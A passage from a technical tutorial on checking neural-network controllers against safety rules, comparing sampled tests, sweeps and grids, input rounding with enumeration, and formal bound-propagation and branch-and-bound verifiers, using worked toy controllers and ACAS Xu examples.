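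**Samples from one trajectory are not independent.** A vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s crosses the zone from 30 m to 10 m in two seconds. A log that records ten states per second gets 20 samples from that approach, so the 200 samples might come from only ten approaches. Counting approaches is safer. If all ten are clean, the upper limit on the share of approaches in which the check would find a violation is 26%.

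**Test data may overlap with training data.** If engineers shuffle all recorded states before setting some aside for testing, most test samples have near-copies in the training set, recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. The network will probably do better on these than on new situations. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) describes a similar problem in nuScenes, a driving dataset widely used to train networks that map the road from sensor data. About 80% of its validation samples and 85% of its test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. Setting aside whole journeys, or preferably whole places, reduces the overlap.

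**The controller may meet different states in use than in testing.** *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) points out that held-out testing relies on training and deployment data having the same distribution, which is hard to maintain outside the laboratory. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a robot that drives to a goal among obstacles. The robot succeeded in 98.3% of simulated runs but 90.0% of 500 physical runs, and its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, and the researchers attribute the drop to factors such as sensor noise and motor delays.

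A controller also influences which states it reaches. A log of human driving contains the situations human drivers get into, but a controller that brakes later than they do will enter the danger zone more often and at higher speeds, where the log has few samples.

**Test samples become weaker evidence each time engineers reuse them.** Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a controller on the same 200 samples, and each version has a fault as large as controller A's but in a different place. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The team can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error by the number of versions, which raises the limit for 20 versions from 3/n to about 6/n. The correction holds only if the developers learn just whether each version passed or failed. Once they have looked at the failing samples and retrained the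 network on them, they need new samples.

### Comparisons with stronger checks

Several studies make it possible to compare a sampled check with a stronger one. They mostly sampled starting states or simulated runs instead of filtering an existing log, but the statistical problem is the same.

In the highway study by Prebet and colleagues, the first network drove without crashing in the simulator's default traffic. When the researchers made the car in front brake hard, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run began in a state from which a crash was avoidable. The default traffic very rarely included hard braking, and the researchers suspect that it also covered only a small part of the admissible starting states. A test set drawn from that traffic would have had the same gaps as the training data.

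The team then trained a second network. In its training, 80% of the starting states came from the region in which a crash is avoidable, and other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at every control step. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 sampled runs with a braking car in front, which puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the crash rate in such runs. The verifier NCubeV still found 11,059 regions of inputs in which the network broke the rule. When the researchers started simulations from a representative point of each region, they saw 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with the front car braking. A few of these crashes were artefacts of the simulator's coarse time steps.

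These results are compatible. The number of regions does not measure their size, and together they may fill only a small part of the input space. The sampled starts may also have missed the more crowded situations, because the researchers had to reduce the density of cars to find enough valid starts.

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained 780 small networks to steer a wheeled robot. Each network received seven distance readings plus the direction and distance of the target, and chose between moving forward, turning left and turning right. All 780 had reached their target in at least 96% of training runs, so there was no obvious reason to prefer any of them. Using the verifier Marabou, the researchers then searched for states in which a network moves forward into an obstacle even though it could have turned, and found them for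 752 networks. Only two networks had no violations in either this check or three further checks for endless turning on the spot.

A 96% success rate leaves room for some collisions, so the networks had not passed a sampled check without failures. Although success rates looked equally good across algorithms, all 260 networks trained with one algorithm could collide, compared with 236 of the 260 trained with another. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that policies the verifier had flagged did misbehave.

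Very large samples can miss violations too. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random ACAS Xu encounters and repeated this 100 times. In encounters where the vertical separation was also shrinking, they found an average of 0.07 near mid-air collisions per batch, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. A batch with no collisions gives an upper limit of two in a million on the collision rate. This limit was correct, since the actual rate was about one in 20 million. The samples were also misleading about the speeds at which collisions can happen. In the sampled collisions, the ownship never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but a search backwards from possible collisions found one at 964 feet per second.

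Sampled checks can still be useful for comparing controllers. In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the robot controller that looked safest in sample-based estimates also had the lowest violation rate under formal verification. Ranking controllers is easier than showing that one has no violations, and samples may well be good enough for it.

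The ranking of controllers depends on what the tester measures at each sample. He et al. compared controllers by the average number of time steps a robot spent within half a metre of an obstacle. They also ran a stronger check on every recorded state. A verifier computed the range of commands the network could issue if its inputs were slightly wrong, and a simulation then tested nine commands from that range for collisions. The controller with the lowest average (1.17 time steps) passed this check in 98.5% of the states from its successful runs, while another with a higher average (1.52) passed in 99.6%.

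This method still starts from recorded states, but it covers a small neighbourhood around each one instead of a single point. It took 2.5 seconds per state. It doesn't prove safety, because the simulation tests only nine of the possible commands, but it is a good way to get more out of a small number of samples.

### Statistical guarantees

Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that a low violation rate is the right goal. They consider it highly unlikely that a trained network behaves correctly on every possible input, because training is a random process. It may be reasonable to accept a network that fails only on inputs that almost never occur. They concede that estimating the rate of a rare failure can take a prohibitive number of samples, and suggest using mathematical analysis of the network to reduce that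 number.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) turns sampling into a test with a formal guarantee. Its tool, PROVERO, requires only that the network can be run and that the samples are independent. To check a safety rule, the user would choose a threshold θ for the violation rate, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If the true rate is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is above θ + η, it returns "no" with at least the same probability. There is no guarantee for rates in between.

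PROVERO checks whether the rate is above or below the threshold. It first tests wide intervals on both sides of the threshold, which need fewer samples, and halves them only while the answer remains unclear. Each test gets a share of the permitted error, as in the correction for reused samples. With a threshold of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1% and an error probability of 1%, PROVERO can stop after 4,246 samples if the true rate is 30%. Estimating the rate precisely and comparing it with the threshold would take over 55 million.

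The researchers tested PROVERO on image classifiers, measuring how often small random changes to a picture alter the result. With a threshold of 0.01% and a tolerance of 0.1%, it needed about 80,000 samples per image on average. A "yes" means, with 99% confidence, that the rate is at most 0.11%. About 4,200 samples without a violation would establish the same limit, but a network with an acceptable rate of 0.01% would fail that simpler test about a third of the time. PROVERO needs more samples because it also protects against such false alarms.

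PROVERO also gave answers where the verifier ERAN could not. ERAN timed out on five large networks with 15 to 50 million hidden nodes, while PROVERO finished within 2,000 seconds per image. On smaller networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the images when the permitted changes were large. Whenever ERAN proved that no permitted change could alter the result, PROVERO also answered "yes". However, a "yes" from PROVERO is not itself such a proof, because it allows for some violations.

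PROVERO is a poor fit for an existing test set because it draws new samples until it can decide, and the test set contains a fixed number. It is better suited to points that the tester generates inside the danger zone.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, combined sampling with a verifier to check controllers that steer a vehicle from camera images. They could sample realistic starting positions, but had no good way to sample everything that changes how a scene looks, such as lighting and road texture. As in the runway study by Katz and colleagues, a generator network stood in for the camera. The researchers drew 2,000 independent starting states and, for each one, used a verifier to try to prove that the vehicle would stay in its lane for a given number of steps, for every image the generator could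 produce.

If the verifier succeeds for V of N starting states, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

With 2,000 states and 95% confidence, the amount subtracted from V/N is about 3 percentage points. If the verifier succeeds for 1,900 states, at least 92% of starting states are safe. If it succeeds for all 2,000, the formula gives 97%, while the 3/n rule, which applies only when there are no failures, gives 99.85%. A failed proof may mean only that the verifier's bounds were too loose, so the true share of safe states can be higher than the formula's result.

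The guarantee assumes that every image the camera could record is close to one the generator can produce. The verifier can't check this. The images were greyscale and measured only 8 by 16 pixels. For a miniature car on a physical track, the researchers adapted the generator using 400 photographs. Adding more starting states would tighten the statistical limit, but it would not account for scenes that the generator cannot reproduce.

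## Sweeping the region with random points, grids and full enumeration

A recorded data set contains only the danger-zone samples that the machine collected. In a sweep, the tester generates the points, anywhere in the zone and in almost any number. Jia and Rinard ran a network with 250 hidden nodes on 860,672 inputs in 0.384 seconds on a single processor core, which is more than two million runs per second. At that speed, the number of points is rarely a problem if the network has few input variables. The main weakness is that most sweeps don't check the space between the points.

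### Random points

In the simplest sweep, the tester draws each input uniformly at random from its range, runs the controller and records the margin. The strip in which controller A wrongly accelerates covers 1.5% of the vehicle's danger zone, so n random points all miss it with probability 0.985ⁿ. This probability is 22% for 100 points, 1% for 300 and less than one in a million for 1,000.

If the sweep finds no violation, the 3/n rule from the previous section now limits the share of the zone's volume in which the controller issues a forbidden command, not how often it does so in operation. A fault that fills a thousandth of the zone may lie where the vehicle spends most of its time. However, the samples really are independent, and adding more takes very little computing time. Three million points take a few seconds and, if none reveals a violation, limit the faulty share to one in a million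 with 95% confidence.

With several inputs, a block that fills only a millionth of the zone's volume can still span a noticeable part of each input's range. In a five-input zone, such a block could span 6.3% of every range, because 0.063⁵ is about 0.000001. In the danger zone of ACAS Xu Property 9, it would cover 315 feet of distance and almost a degree of bearing. Three million random points would all miss it about 5% of the time.

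Random points also rarely land near the corners of a zone with many inputs. With five inputs, only about one point in 100,000 has every input within 5% of either end of its range. A five-input box has 32 corners, so it makes sense to test them all separately.

### Evenly spread points

Random points form clumps and leave gaps. Latin hypercube sampling reduces this by dividing each input's range into as many equal slices as there are points and placing one point in each slice.

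For a single input, a Sobol sequence starts with 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4 and then keeps halving the gaps. For two inputs, exactly one of the first 64 points falls in each cell of an 8 by 8 grid, and exactly one falls in each of 64 equal slices of either input. The 64 points therefore test 64 different distances, while an ordinary 8 by 8 grid tests only eight.

Even spacing usually finds a fault of a given size with fewer points than random sampling, but it can miss a fault that lines up with the pattern. Controller A's strip contains the points whose scaled inputs add up to between 1.24 and 1.26. None of the first 128 points of the standard two-input Sobol sequence has a sum in that range, although 128 random points would all miss the strip only 14% of the time. A random shuffle of the sequence ("scrambling") keeps the even spread and makes such a miss much less likely.

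### Gradient-guided search

The sweeps so far choose their points without looking at the margins. A gradient-guided search uses each margin to decide where to look next. The calculation that adjusts a network's weights during training can also produce the gradient, which is the slope of the margin with respect to each input. The usual method, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the zone.
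2. Move every input by a small step in the direction that lowers the margin.
3. If an input has left its range, move it back to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat until the margin is zero or negative, or until the permitted number of steps runs out. Then start again elsewhere.

Suppose the search on controller A starts at 20 m and 12.1 m/s. The scaled inputs are 0.5 and 0.71, their sum z is 1.21 and the margin is 0.6. Raising either input lowers the margin, so the search raises both by 0.01, which brings z to 1.23 and the margin to 0.2. The next step reaches z = 1.25, at 20.4 m and 12.3 m/s, where the margin is −0.2 and the controller accelerates.

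The search reaches the strip from any start with z between 1.19 and 1.31 if its steps are small enough. Those starts make up 9% of the zone, six times as much as the strip. The chance that 100 random starts all fall outside that range is less than one in 10,000, whereas 100 random points without a search have a 22% chance of missing the strip. Even the unlucky Sobol sequence would find the strip with this search, because three of its first 128 points lie on the slope beside it.

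The search fails from the other 91% of starts because the margin there is exactly 1 in every direction, so the gradient is zero. Its step size can also make it fail. With steps of 0.05 in each input, a search that starts at z = 1.20 jumps to 1.30 and back, and the margin is 0.8 at both points.

In the 2026 verification competition, a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple searched for violations only by projected gradient descent. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for the winning tool, which was run on more benchmarks. Several full verifiers also start with such a search or with plain sampling, which can make a proof attempt unnecessary.

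An unsuccessful search is much less informative than a successful one. On controller B, the search ends at a margin of 0.4, which is the lowest value in the zone, but the search alone does not rule out a lower value elsewhere. Kaulen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a benchmark that exploits this weakness. Every property in it has a violation, and its designers hid some of the violations where projected gradient descent has difficulty finding them.

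### A sampling tool that reports "holds"

SobolBox, which Sarthak Das entered in the 2025 competition, treats an unsuccessful search as a positive result. It runs the network on Sobol points, picks out the highest and lowest outputs and uses a local optimiser to push them further. It then treats the extremes it has found as the full range of each output. If no combination of outputs within these ranges breaks the rule, it reports that the property holds.

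The estimated ranges can be too narrow but never too wide. If such a tool tested controller A on the first 64 Sobol points, it would miss the 9% of the zone where the margin is below 1. *Accelerate* would score zero at all 64 points, leaving a local optimiser no slope to follow. The tool would then estimate that *accelerate* always scores zero and report "holds".

In the 2025 competition, SobolBox had 55 incorrect results when the organisers checked counterexamples strictly. These included wrong verdicts and violations reported without a valid counterexample. 33 came from SAT ReLU, 21 from safeNLP and one from ACAS Xu. The table compares these three benchmarks with two on which SobolBox made no errors.

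| Benchmark | What the networks do | Inputs | Violations SobolBox found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | Compute random piecewise linear functions | 2 | 17 of 17 | 0 |
| cGAN | Generate road images and estimate distance | 5 | 10 of 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise turns | 5 | 43 of 47 | 1 |
| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 30 | 215 of 647 | 21 |
| SAT ReLU | Encode logic puzzles | 2 to 100 | 10 of 50 | 33 |

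In SAT ReLU, an extreme case, a violation exists only where every input is exactly 0 or 1 and the combination solves the puzzle. These violations are isolated points with no volume, so ordinary random sampling would almost never hit one.

When the organisers accepted counterexamples with a tolerance of 0.000001, the number of incorrect results rose from 55 to 437. The entire increase came from the safeNLP benchmark, where the count rose from 21 to 403. Under strict checking, SobolBox had 795 correct "holds" verdicts on that benchmark, but nearly half of them counted as incorrect once borderline counterexamples from other tools were accepted.

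SobolBox did much better on ACAS Xu. Of the 186 questions, it answered 161 correctly and left 24 open. It found most of the violations in about 2.7 seconds, roughly the time the program takes to start. It correctly reported that 118 properties hold but did not prove them, though other tools did. Its one incorrect answer was a "holds" verdict on a property for which five other tools found a violation, one of them only after 96 of the permitted 116 seconds.

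*BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025), an earlier tool by the same developer, used even fewer points. It took 20 Latin hypercube points per input, or 100 for an ACAS Xu network, and refined the most promising region with a local optimiser. In 50 runs it reported 20 properties as holding and 15 as violated, and left 15 undecided. At least two of the "holds" verdicts appear to be wrong, because other tools, including SobolBox, later found violations of Property 2 on the same networks, N₄,₁ and N₅,₁.

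The 2026 version of SobolBox searches more thoroughly. For networks with yes-or-no inputs, it no longer reports "holds", because a random search cannot prove that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues list only two incorrect results for this version, but it settled 559 questions, compared with 1,439 the year before.

### Grids

A grid covers the zone at regular intervals. For the vehicle, a grid with 11 values per input tests every 2 m of distance and every 1 m/s of closing speed. Controller A passes at all 121 points, with a lowest margin of 0.8. The scaled inputs on this grid are multiples of 0.1, so their sum can be 1.2 or 1.3 but is never in the strip between 1.24 and 1.26.

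The margin is 1 at 104 points and 0.8 at the other 17, which all lie along one diagonal. A tester who maps the margins instead of just counting violations would probably examine that diagonal more closely.

A finer grid can miss a fault that a coarser one finds. In a 21 by 21 grid, 16 of the 441 points lie in the strip, with margins of −0.2. A 31 by 31 grid has more than twice as many points, but the sums nearest the strip are 1.233 and 1.267, so controller A passes everywhere again, with a lowest margin of 0.13. Only a spacing of 0.02 or less is certain to hit this strip, and in practice nobody knows the width of a fault before finding it.

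### How a grid can become a proof

A grid proves the rule if the margin cannot fall to zero between neighbouring points. To show that, the tester needs a limit on how fast the margin can change:

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · (largest difference between x and y in any one input)

The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. Every point of the zone lies within half a grid step of some grid point in every input. If r is this half-step, the margin at any point in the zone is at least the lowest margin on the grid minus L · r. The rule therefore holds everywhere in the zone if

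lowest margin on the grid > L · r

Controller A's margin changes by at most 20 per unit of z. Moving both inputs by the same amount changes z by twice that amount, so L is 40. Controller B's slope is half as steep, so its L is 20.

| Controller | Grid | Half-step r | Margin needed (L · r) | Lowest margin found | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 by 11 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.8 | No |
| A | 31 by 31 | 0.0167 | 0.67 | 0.13 | No |
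| B | 11 by 11 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.9 | No |
| B | 41 by 41 | 0.0125 | 0.25 | 0.4 | Yes |

The last row is a proof for the whole zone, including the points between the 1,681 that the tester ran. If L is correct, no grid will produce a false proof for controller A.

The tester can save runs by refining the grid only where the margin is low. On a 21 by 21 grid, controller B needs a margin of 0.5, and only the 16 points on the diagonal fall short. Splitting the cells around those points into quarters takes at most 64 more runs, and every quarter then has more than the 0.25 it needs. This completes the proof in about 500 runs instead of 1,681. Many verifiers also split only the undecided parts.

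L is hard to find for a real network. A simple method multiplies one factor per layer, where the factor is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights at any node in that layer. The ReLU step never increases a difference, so the product of these factors is a valid L. For controller B, the hidden layer's factor is 2. The output weights are 10, −20 and 10, so the output layer's factor is 40 and the product is 80, four times the true value. The product is too large because the method assumes that the effects of the three hidden nodes always add up, but they partly cancel. With L = 80, the proof takes about 10,000 points instead of 1,681.

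The overestimate grows with every layer. An ACAS Xu network has seven layers of weights, so if each contributed a factor of 10, the product would be ten million, and no practical grid would be fine enough. A verifier gets much tighter limits by analysing small parts of the zone separately.

Estimating L from the sweep itself can produce a false proof. On the 11 by 11 grid, controller A's margin changes by at most 0.2 between neighbouring points, which are 0.1 apart, so L appears to be 2. The required margin would then be 0.1, and the grid has 0.8, so the controller would be certified even though it accelerates towards obstacles.

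Random points can also support a guarantee if L is known. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, use this idea to estimate all the outputs a function can produce. They run it on random inputs, take the smallest convex shape that contains the results and enlarge it by a safety distance ε. To bound the chance of error, they imagine covering the boundary of the input set with D small balls and calculate how likely it is that one of them receives no sample. If each sample has at least a probability Λ of landing in any given ball, the enlarged shape contains every possible output with probability at least

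1 − D · (1 − Λ)ᴹ

after M samples. The size of the balls depends on ε and L, so a steeper function needs smaller balls and more samples. Sampling near the boundary of the input set is enough for them because they assume that the extreme outputs come from there. A controller's lowest margin may lie in the middle of the zone, in which case the samples have to cover all of it.

The same reasoning could be applied to controller B by dividing the zone into 3,600 equal cells, 60 along each side. If every cell contains at least one sample and all the sampled margins are above 0.33, the rule holds throughout the zone. About 40,000 random points give a 95% probability that every cell contains at least one. The grid needs only 1,681 points and leaves no such uncertainty, so it is the better choice for a box with two inputs. Random samples are more useful when the zone has an irregular shape that a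 grid does not fit.

### More inputs

Extending the 41 by 41 grid to five inputs, with 41 values for each, would take 41⁵ points, or about 116 million. Jia and Rinard's two networks processed roughly one and two million inputs per second, so checking every point would take one to two minutes. With ten inputs, the grid would have about 13 quadrillion points, and checking them would take about two centuries at the faster rate.

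The spacing usually has to shrink as well, because L measures the effect of moving all the inputs at once. If controller B used the sum of five inputs instead of two, L would rise from 20 to 50. Proving the same lowest margin of 0.4 would then require 64 values per input, or about a billion grid points.

### Rounding the inputs

The slope bound is necessary only because the controller can receive inputs that lie between the grid points. Input quantization removes those inputs by rounding every measurement to the nearest value in a fixed, finite set before it reaches the network. If q is the rounding function and f the network, the controller computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x). Measurements that round to the same values produce the same scores and therefore the same command, so one run of the network checks them all. A sweep through every rounded value in the zone is then a complete proof that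 requires no slope bound or analysis of the weights.

Suppose the vehicle's software rounds distances to the nearest 2 m and closing speeds to the nearest 1 m/s. Controller A can then receive only 121 different inputs in the danger zone. These are the points of the 11 by 11 grid, and controller A brakes on all of them. The grid sweep therefore proves that the controller obeys the rule when its inputs are rounded, although it did not prove this for unrounded inputs.

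Rounding can also make the problem worse. If the software rounds to 1 m and 0.5 m/s instead, 16 of the 441 possible inputs lie in the strip. Each one represents all the measurements that round to it, so the controller accelerates in 3.75% of the zone instead of 1.5%. The sweep is certain to find this because it runs all 441 inputs.

The proof applies only if the deployed controller uses exactly the same rounding. If an engineer later removes the rounding to make the commands smoother, the strip comes back and the proof no longer applies.

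### Enumerating an ACAS Xu network

Jia and Rinard tried this on networks of the ACAS Xu type. They chose the rounded values to match the lookup table from which their own networks had learned. The table has 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and 4 for each of the two speeds:

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states

They added the rounding to networks they had already trained. It changed nothing at the table's own states, since these round to themselves, and increased the running time by about 2%.

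One study compared two ways of checking Property 9, which requires "strong left" for a nearby intruder. The verifier ReluVal analysed the networks without rounding and used several processor cores, while enumeration used a single core.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 of 50 nodes | 7 of 100 nodes |
| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
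| Enumeration, 60 states in the zone | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network as on the smaller one, but enumerating all the states took only about twice as long. A verifier has to deal with the many combinations of active and inactive nodes, while enumeration just runs the network on each state. One pass through all the states can also check any number of rules.

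The comparison somewhat favours enumeration, because ReluVal's result holds for every possible measurement, while the enumeration's result holds only if measurements are rounded before they reach the network. ReluVal also dates from 2018, and newer verifiers are much faster.

Enumeration can also run the same code on the same hardware as the finished controller, so the result includes every rounding error in the arithmetic. Many verifiers ignore these errors. Enumeration works for any kind of network, including designs that no verifier supports.

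The paper is inconsistent about which command it tests for. Its specification of Property 9 requires "strong left", as does the original definition by Katz and colleagues, but its description of the results says the network must give "weak right" in all 60 states. This is probably a slip, since "weak right" is the previous advisory in this property. It would matter if the code contained the same mistake, because a network that satisfied the property everywhere would then fail in every state. The paper reports how long the checks took, but not whether the two networks passed.

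The figure of 60 states is also too low. It counts only the table states inside the danger zone, but measurements inside the zone can round to states outside it. The zone includes intruders up to 22.9 degrees to the right, and the table's angles are 9 degrees apart, so any angle between 22.5 and 22.9 degrees rounds to 27 degrees, which is outside the zone. A complete check of Property 9 needs those states too, for a total of 90. Jia and Rinard's formula includes them, because it defines the states to check as all rounded values of inputs in the zone. The extra runs take almost no time, and the pass through all 860,672 states already covers them.

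Rounding makes the controller react to a less accurate picture of the encounter. An angle can be off by up to 4.5 degrees, which at a distance of 7,000 feet shifts the intruder's apparent position by about 550 feet. The accuracy figures in the table above do not reflect this, because Jia and Rinard measured them at states in the lookup table, where rounding has no effect. They argue that the loss is acceptable because simulations by Julian and colleagues produced effective advisories using the nearest entry of the lookup table. That is reasonable evidence, but Jia and Rinard did not simulate encounters with their own rounded networks.

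If the controller only ever receives the table's states, engineers could store the table instead of a network, but it would take up about 17 MB (five four-byte scores for each of 860,672 states), compared with about 0.25 MB for the larger network. The rounded network is in effect a compressed table, and the enumeration checks every entry.

This approach has the same limit as a grid, because the number of states multiplies with every input. Adding a sixth input with 41 values would raise the total to 35 million, which would still take less than a minute to check. Adding five such inputs instead of one would raise it to about 100 trillion, which would take more than a year. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding strongly related inputs together, so that the sweep can skip combinations that never occur. Even with this method, camera images have too many possible versions to enumerate. Their pixels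 already have a finite number of brightness levels, usually 256, but even the tiny runway images of 8 by 16 pixels have about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions.

### Controllers designed for finite inputs

Jia and Rinard added rounding to a finished network, but some newer controllers are built with it. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues work with controllers that divide the possible measurements into a finite number of boxes, called policy cells, and issue one fixed command in each. According to earlier studies they cite, even coarse rounding of the inputs often reduces performance only slightly on standard control tasks.

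Their example is the Differentiable Weightless Controller. Engineers train it with gradients, like an ordinary neural network, but the result is a circuit made mainly of small lookup tables. A typical table takes six yes-or-no inputs and stores an output for each of the 64 combinations. The circuit can run without floating-point multiplication, so its commands do not depend on how the processor rounds decimals. Kresse and colleagues report that such controllers perform about as well as conventional networks on difficult tasks, including controlling a simulated humanoid robot.

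To check a single-command rule, the tester only has to look up the command in every policy cell that overlaps the danger zone. Having one fixed command per cell also makes it easier to follow the system over many steps and to correct a single cell without changing the rest of the controller.

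## Formal verification of the network over the whole region

A grid can prove a rule only if there is also a bound on how fast the margin can change, and that bound is hard to find for a deep network. A verifier instead bounds the margin itself over one set of inputs at a time, and splits the set when the bounds are too loose. Nearly all current tools alternate between these two steps, but they differ in how they compute the bounds and what they split.

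Controllers A and B are small enough to verify by hand over the whole danger zone, which is a square in the scaled inputs x₁ and x₂.

### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, layer by layer:

1. Both inputs run from 0 to 1, so their sum z runs from 0 to 2.
2. The three hidden nodes compute z − 1.19, z − 1.25 and z − 1.31. These run from −1.19 to 0.81, from −1.25 to 0.75 and from −1.31 to 0.69.
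3. ReLU replaces negative values by zero, so the nodes' outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃ run from 0 to 0.81, 0.75 and 0.69.
4. The combination t = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ is at most 0.81 − 0 + 0.69 = 1.5 and at least 0 − 1.5 + 0 = −1.5.
5. The margin is 1 − 20t for controller A, so it lies between −29 and 31. For controller B it is 1 − 10t and lies between −14 and 16.

Both ranges contain zero, so they don't show whether either controller ever issues the forbidden command. The ranges are correct but far too wide, since the true margins run from −0.2 to 1 for the first controller and from 0.4 to 1 for the second. This happens because step 4 combines values that cannot occur together. The first node outputs 0.81 only at z = 2, but the second outputs zero only when z is at most 1.25. In a deeper network, each additional layer adds to this error.

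Computing interval bounds takes little more computation than running the network twice, and the bounds get tighter as the box shrinks. For example, if both inputs are at most 0.5, then z is at most 1, so all three nodes output zero and the margin is exactly 1. A verifier can therefore divide the zone into quarters, check each one, and divide again any that it can't settle. This eventually proves that controller B obeys the rule, but only after 1,541 boxes, most of them 31 cm by 0.16 m/s. More than half of these small boxes lie in the region above z = 1.31, where the three nodes cancel out exactly.

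### Linear bounds

Linear bounds reduce this waste by limiting each node's value with a linear function of the inputs instead of a fixed number. The best-known version is CROWN, which several leading tools use.

Take a node whose sum a lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, so that its state is undecided. The graph of its output is flat up to a = 0 and then rises to u. A straight line between the two ends of this graph never falls below it. A line through the bend with any slope α between 0 and 1 never rises above it:

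α · a ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u · (a − l) / (u − l)

For the first node, l is −1.19 and u is 0.81, which gives h₁ ≤ 0.405z. In the same way, h₃ ≤ 0.345z. An upper limit on t needs a lower limit on h₂, because t subtracts it, and that limit is α(z − 1.25). Together:

t ≤ 0.405z + 0.345z − 2α(z − 1.25) = (0.75 − 2α)z + 2.5α

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 1.5 at z = 2, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.375, z drops out and t is at most 0.9375 everywhere. Controller A's margin is then at least −17.75 and controller B's at least −8.375. These bounds don't yet settle whether either controller is safe, but they are much closer to the true values because h₁, h₂ and h₃ are now all formulas in the same z, so a rise in one can partly cancel a rise in another.

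Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so a tool can search for good slopes without risking a false proof. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, adjusting the slopes of all undecided nodes together.

In a deeper network, the tool works backwards from the output. It writes the margin as a formula in the nodes of the last hidden layer, then replaces each undecided node with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the node's weight. This gives a formula in the nodes of the layer before, and the tool repeats the step until only the inputs remain. To find the formula's lowest value over a box, it sets each input with a positive coefficient to its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient to its highest. Drawing the lines requires l and u for every node, so the tool first has to bound the hidden layers in the same way.

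A node that cannot change state within the box needs no approximation. Splitting the input region therefore helps linear bounds much more than intervals. Controller B now needs 53 boxes instead of 1,541, and the region above z = 1.31 is no longer a problem.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the zone into smaller parts is one form of branch and bound. The other is to split on the state of a ReLU node, assuming first that it is active and then that it is inactive. In either case, a linear formula describes the node exactly, and the assumption limits which inputs are possible.

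Three nodes have eight combinations of states, but only four can occur:

| Range of z | Active nodes | t | Lowest margin, A | Lowest margin, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.19 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.19 to 1.25 | first | z − 1.19 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.25 to 1.31 | first and second | 1.31 − z | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.31 to 2 | all three | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The other four cases are impossible. For example, the second node is active only when z is above 1.25, and the first node is always active there. The network is linear within each possible case, so these minima are exact. Controller B's margin never falls below 0.4, which proves that it follows the rule. Controller A's margin falls to −0.2 at z = 1.25, for instance at the input (0.625, 0.625), which is a distance of 22.5 m and a closing speed of 11.25 m/s. Running the network on that input confirms this margin.

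Nobody could list all the cases for 300 nodes. A verifier therefore calculates bounds after every split and stops as soon as they settle a case. For controller B, one split is enough:

- If the second node is inactive, z is at most 1.25. The third node is then inactive too, and t equals h₁, which is at most 0.06.
- If the second node is active, z is at least 1.25 and the first node is active as well. Only the third node is undecided, and its upper line is 0.92(z − 1.25). So t is at most 1.31 − z + 0.92(z − 1.25), which is never more than 0.06.

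The margin is at least 0.4 in both cases. The proof takes three bound calculations, including the unsuccessful one for the undivided zone. Splitting on the first node instead would have left one case with a lower bound of −0.11 and required another split. For controller A, both cases give a bound of −0.2 at z = 1.25, so the verifier runs the network at that point and finds the counterexample. In larger networks, the point where a bound is lowest is only a candidate counterexample, because the bound may be lower than the true margin.

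A condition such as z ≤ 1.25 cuts diagonally across the square, so the part that satisfies it is not a box. β-CROWN handles this by subtracting β(z − 1.25), with β ≥ 0, from an upper limit on t. Where the condition holds, z − 1.25 is never positive, so the subtraction never lowers the limit and it stays valid. A well-chosen β lowers the limit's maximum over the full box. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this method with optimised slopes and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. In 2025 its developers added a step that also uses the splits to narrow the ranges of the hidden nodes. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the developers found that this step could cut the running time on one class of control problems by more than half.

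What most tools split depends on the problem. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs for small networks and the ReLU nodes for larger ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and ReLU nodes at the same time.

### Exact solvers

Some verifiers hand the network to a general solver for linear constraints, with additions to handle the ReLUs. The first to do this successfully for ACAS Xu was Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built on the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. It works roughly like this:

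1. Treat the sum and the output of each ReLU node as two separate variables and ignore the connection between them.
2. Use simplex to find values that satisfy all the other conditions, including the forbidden output.
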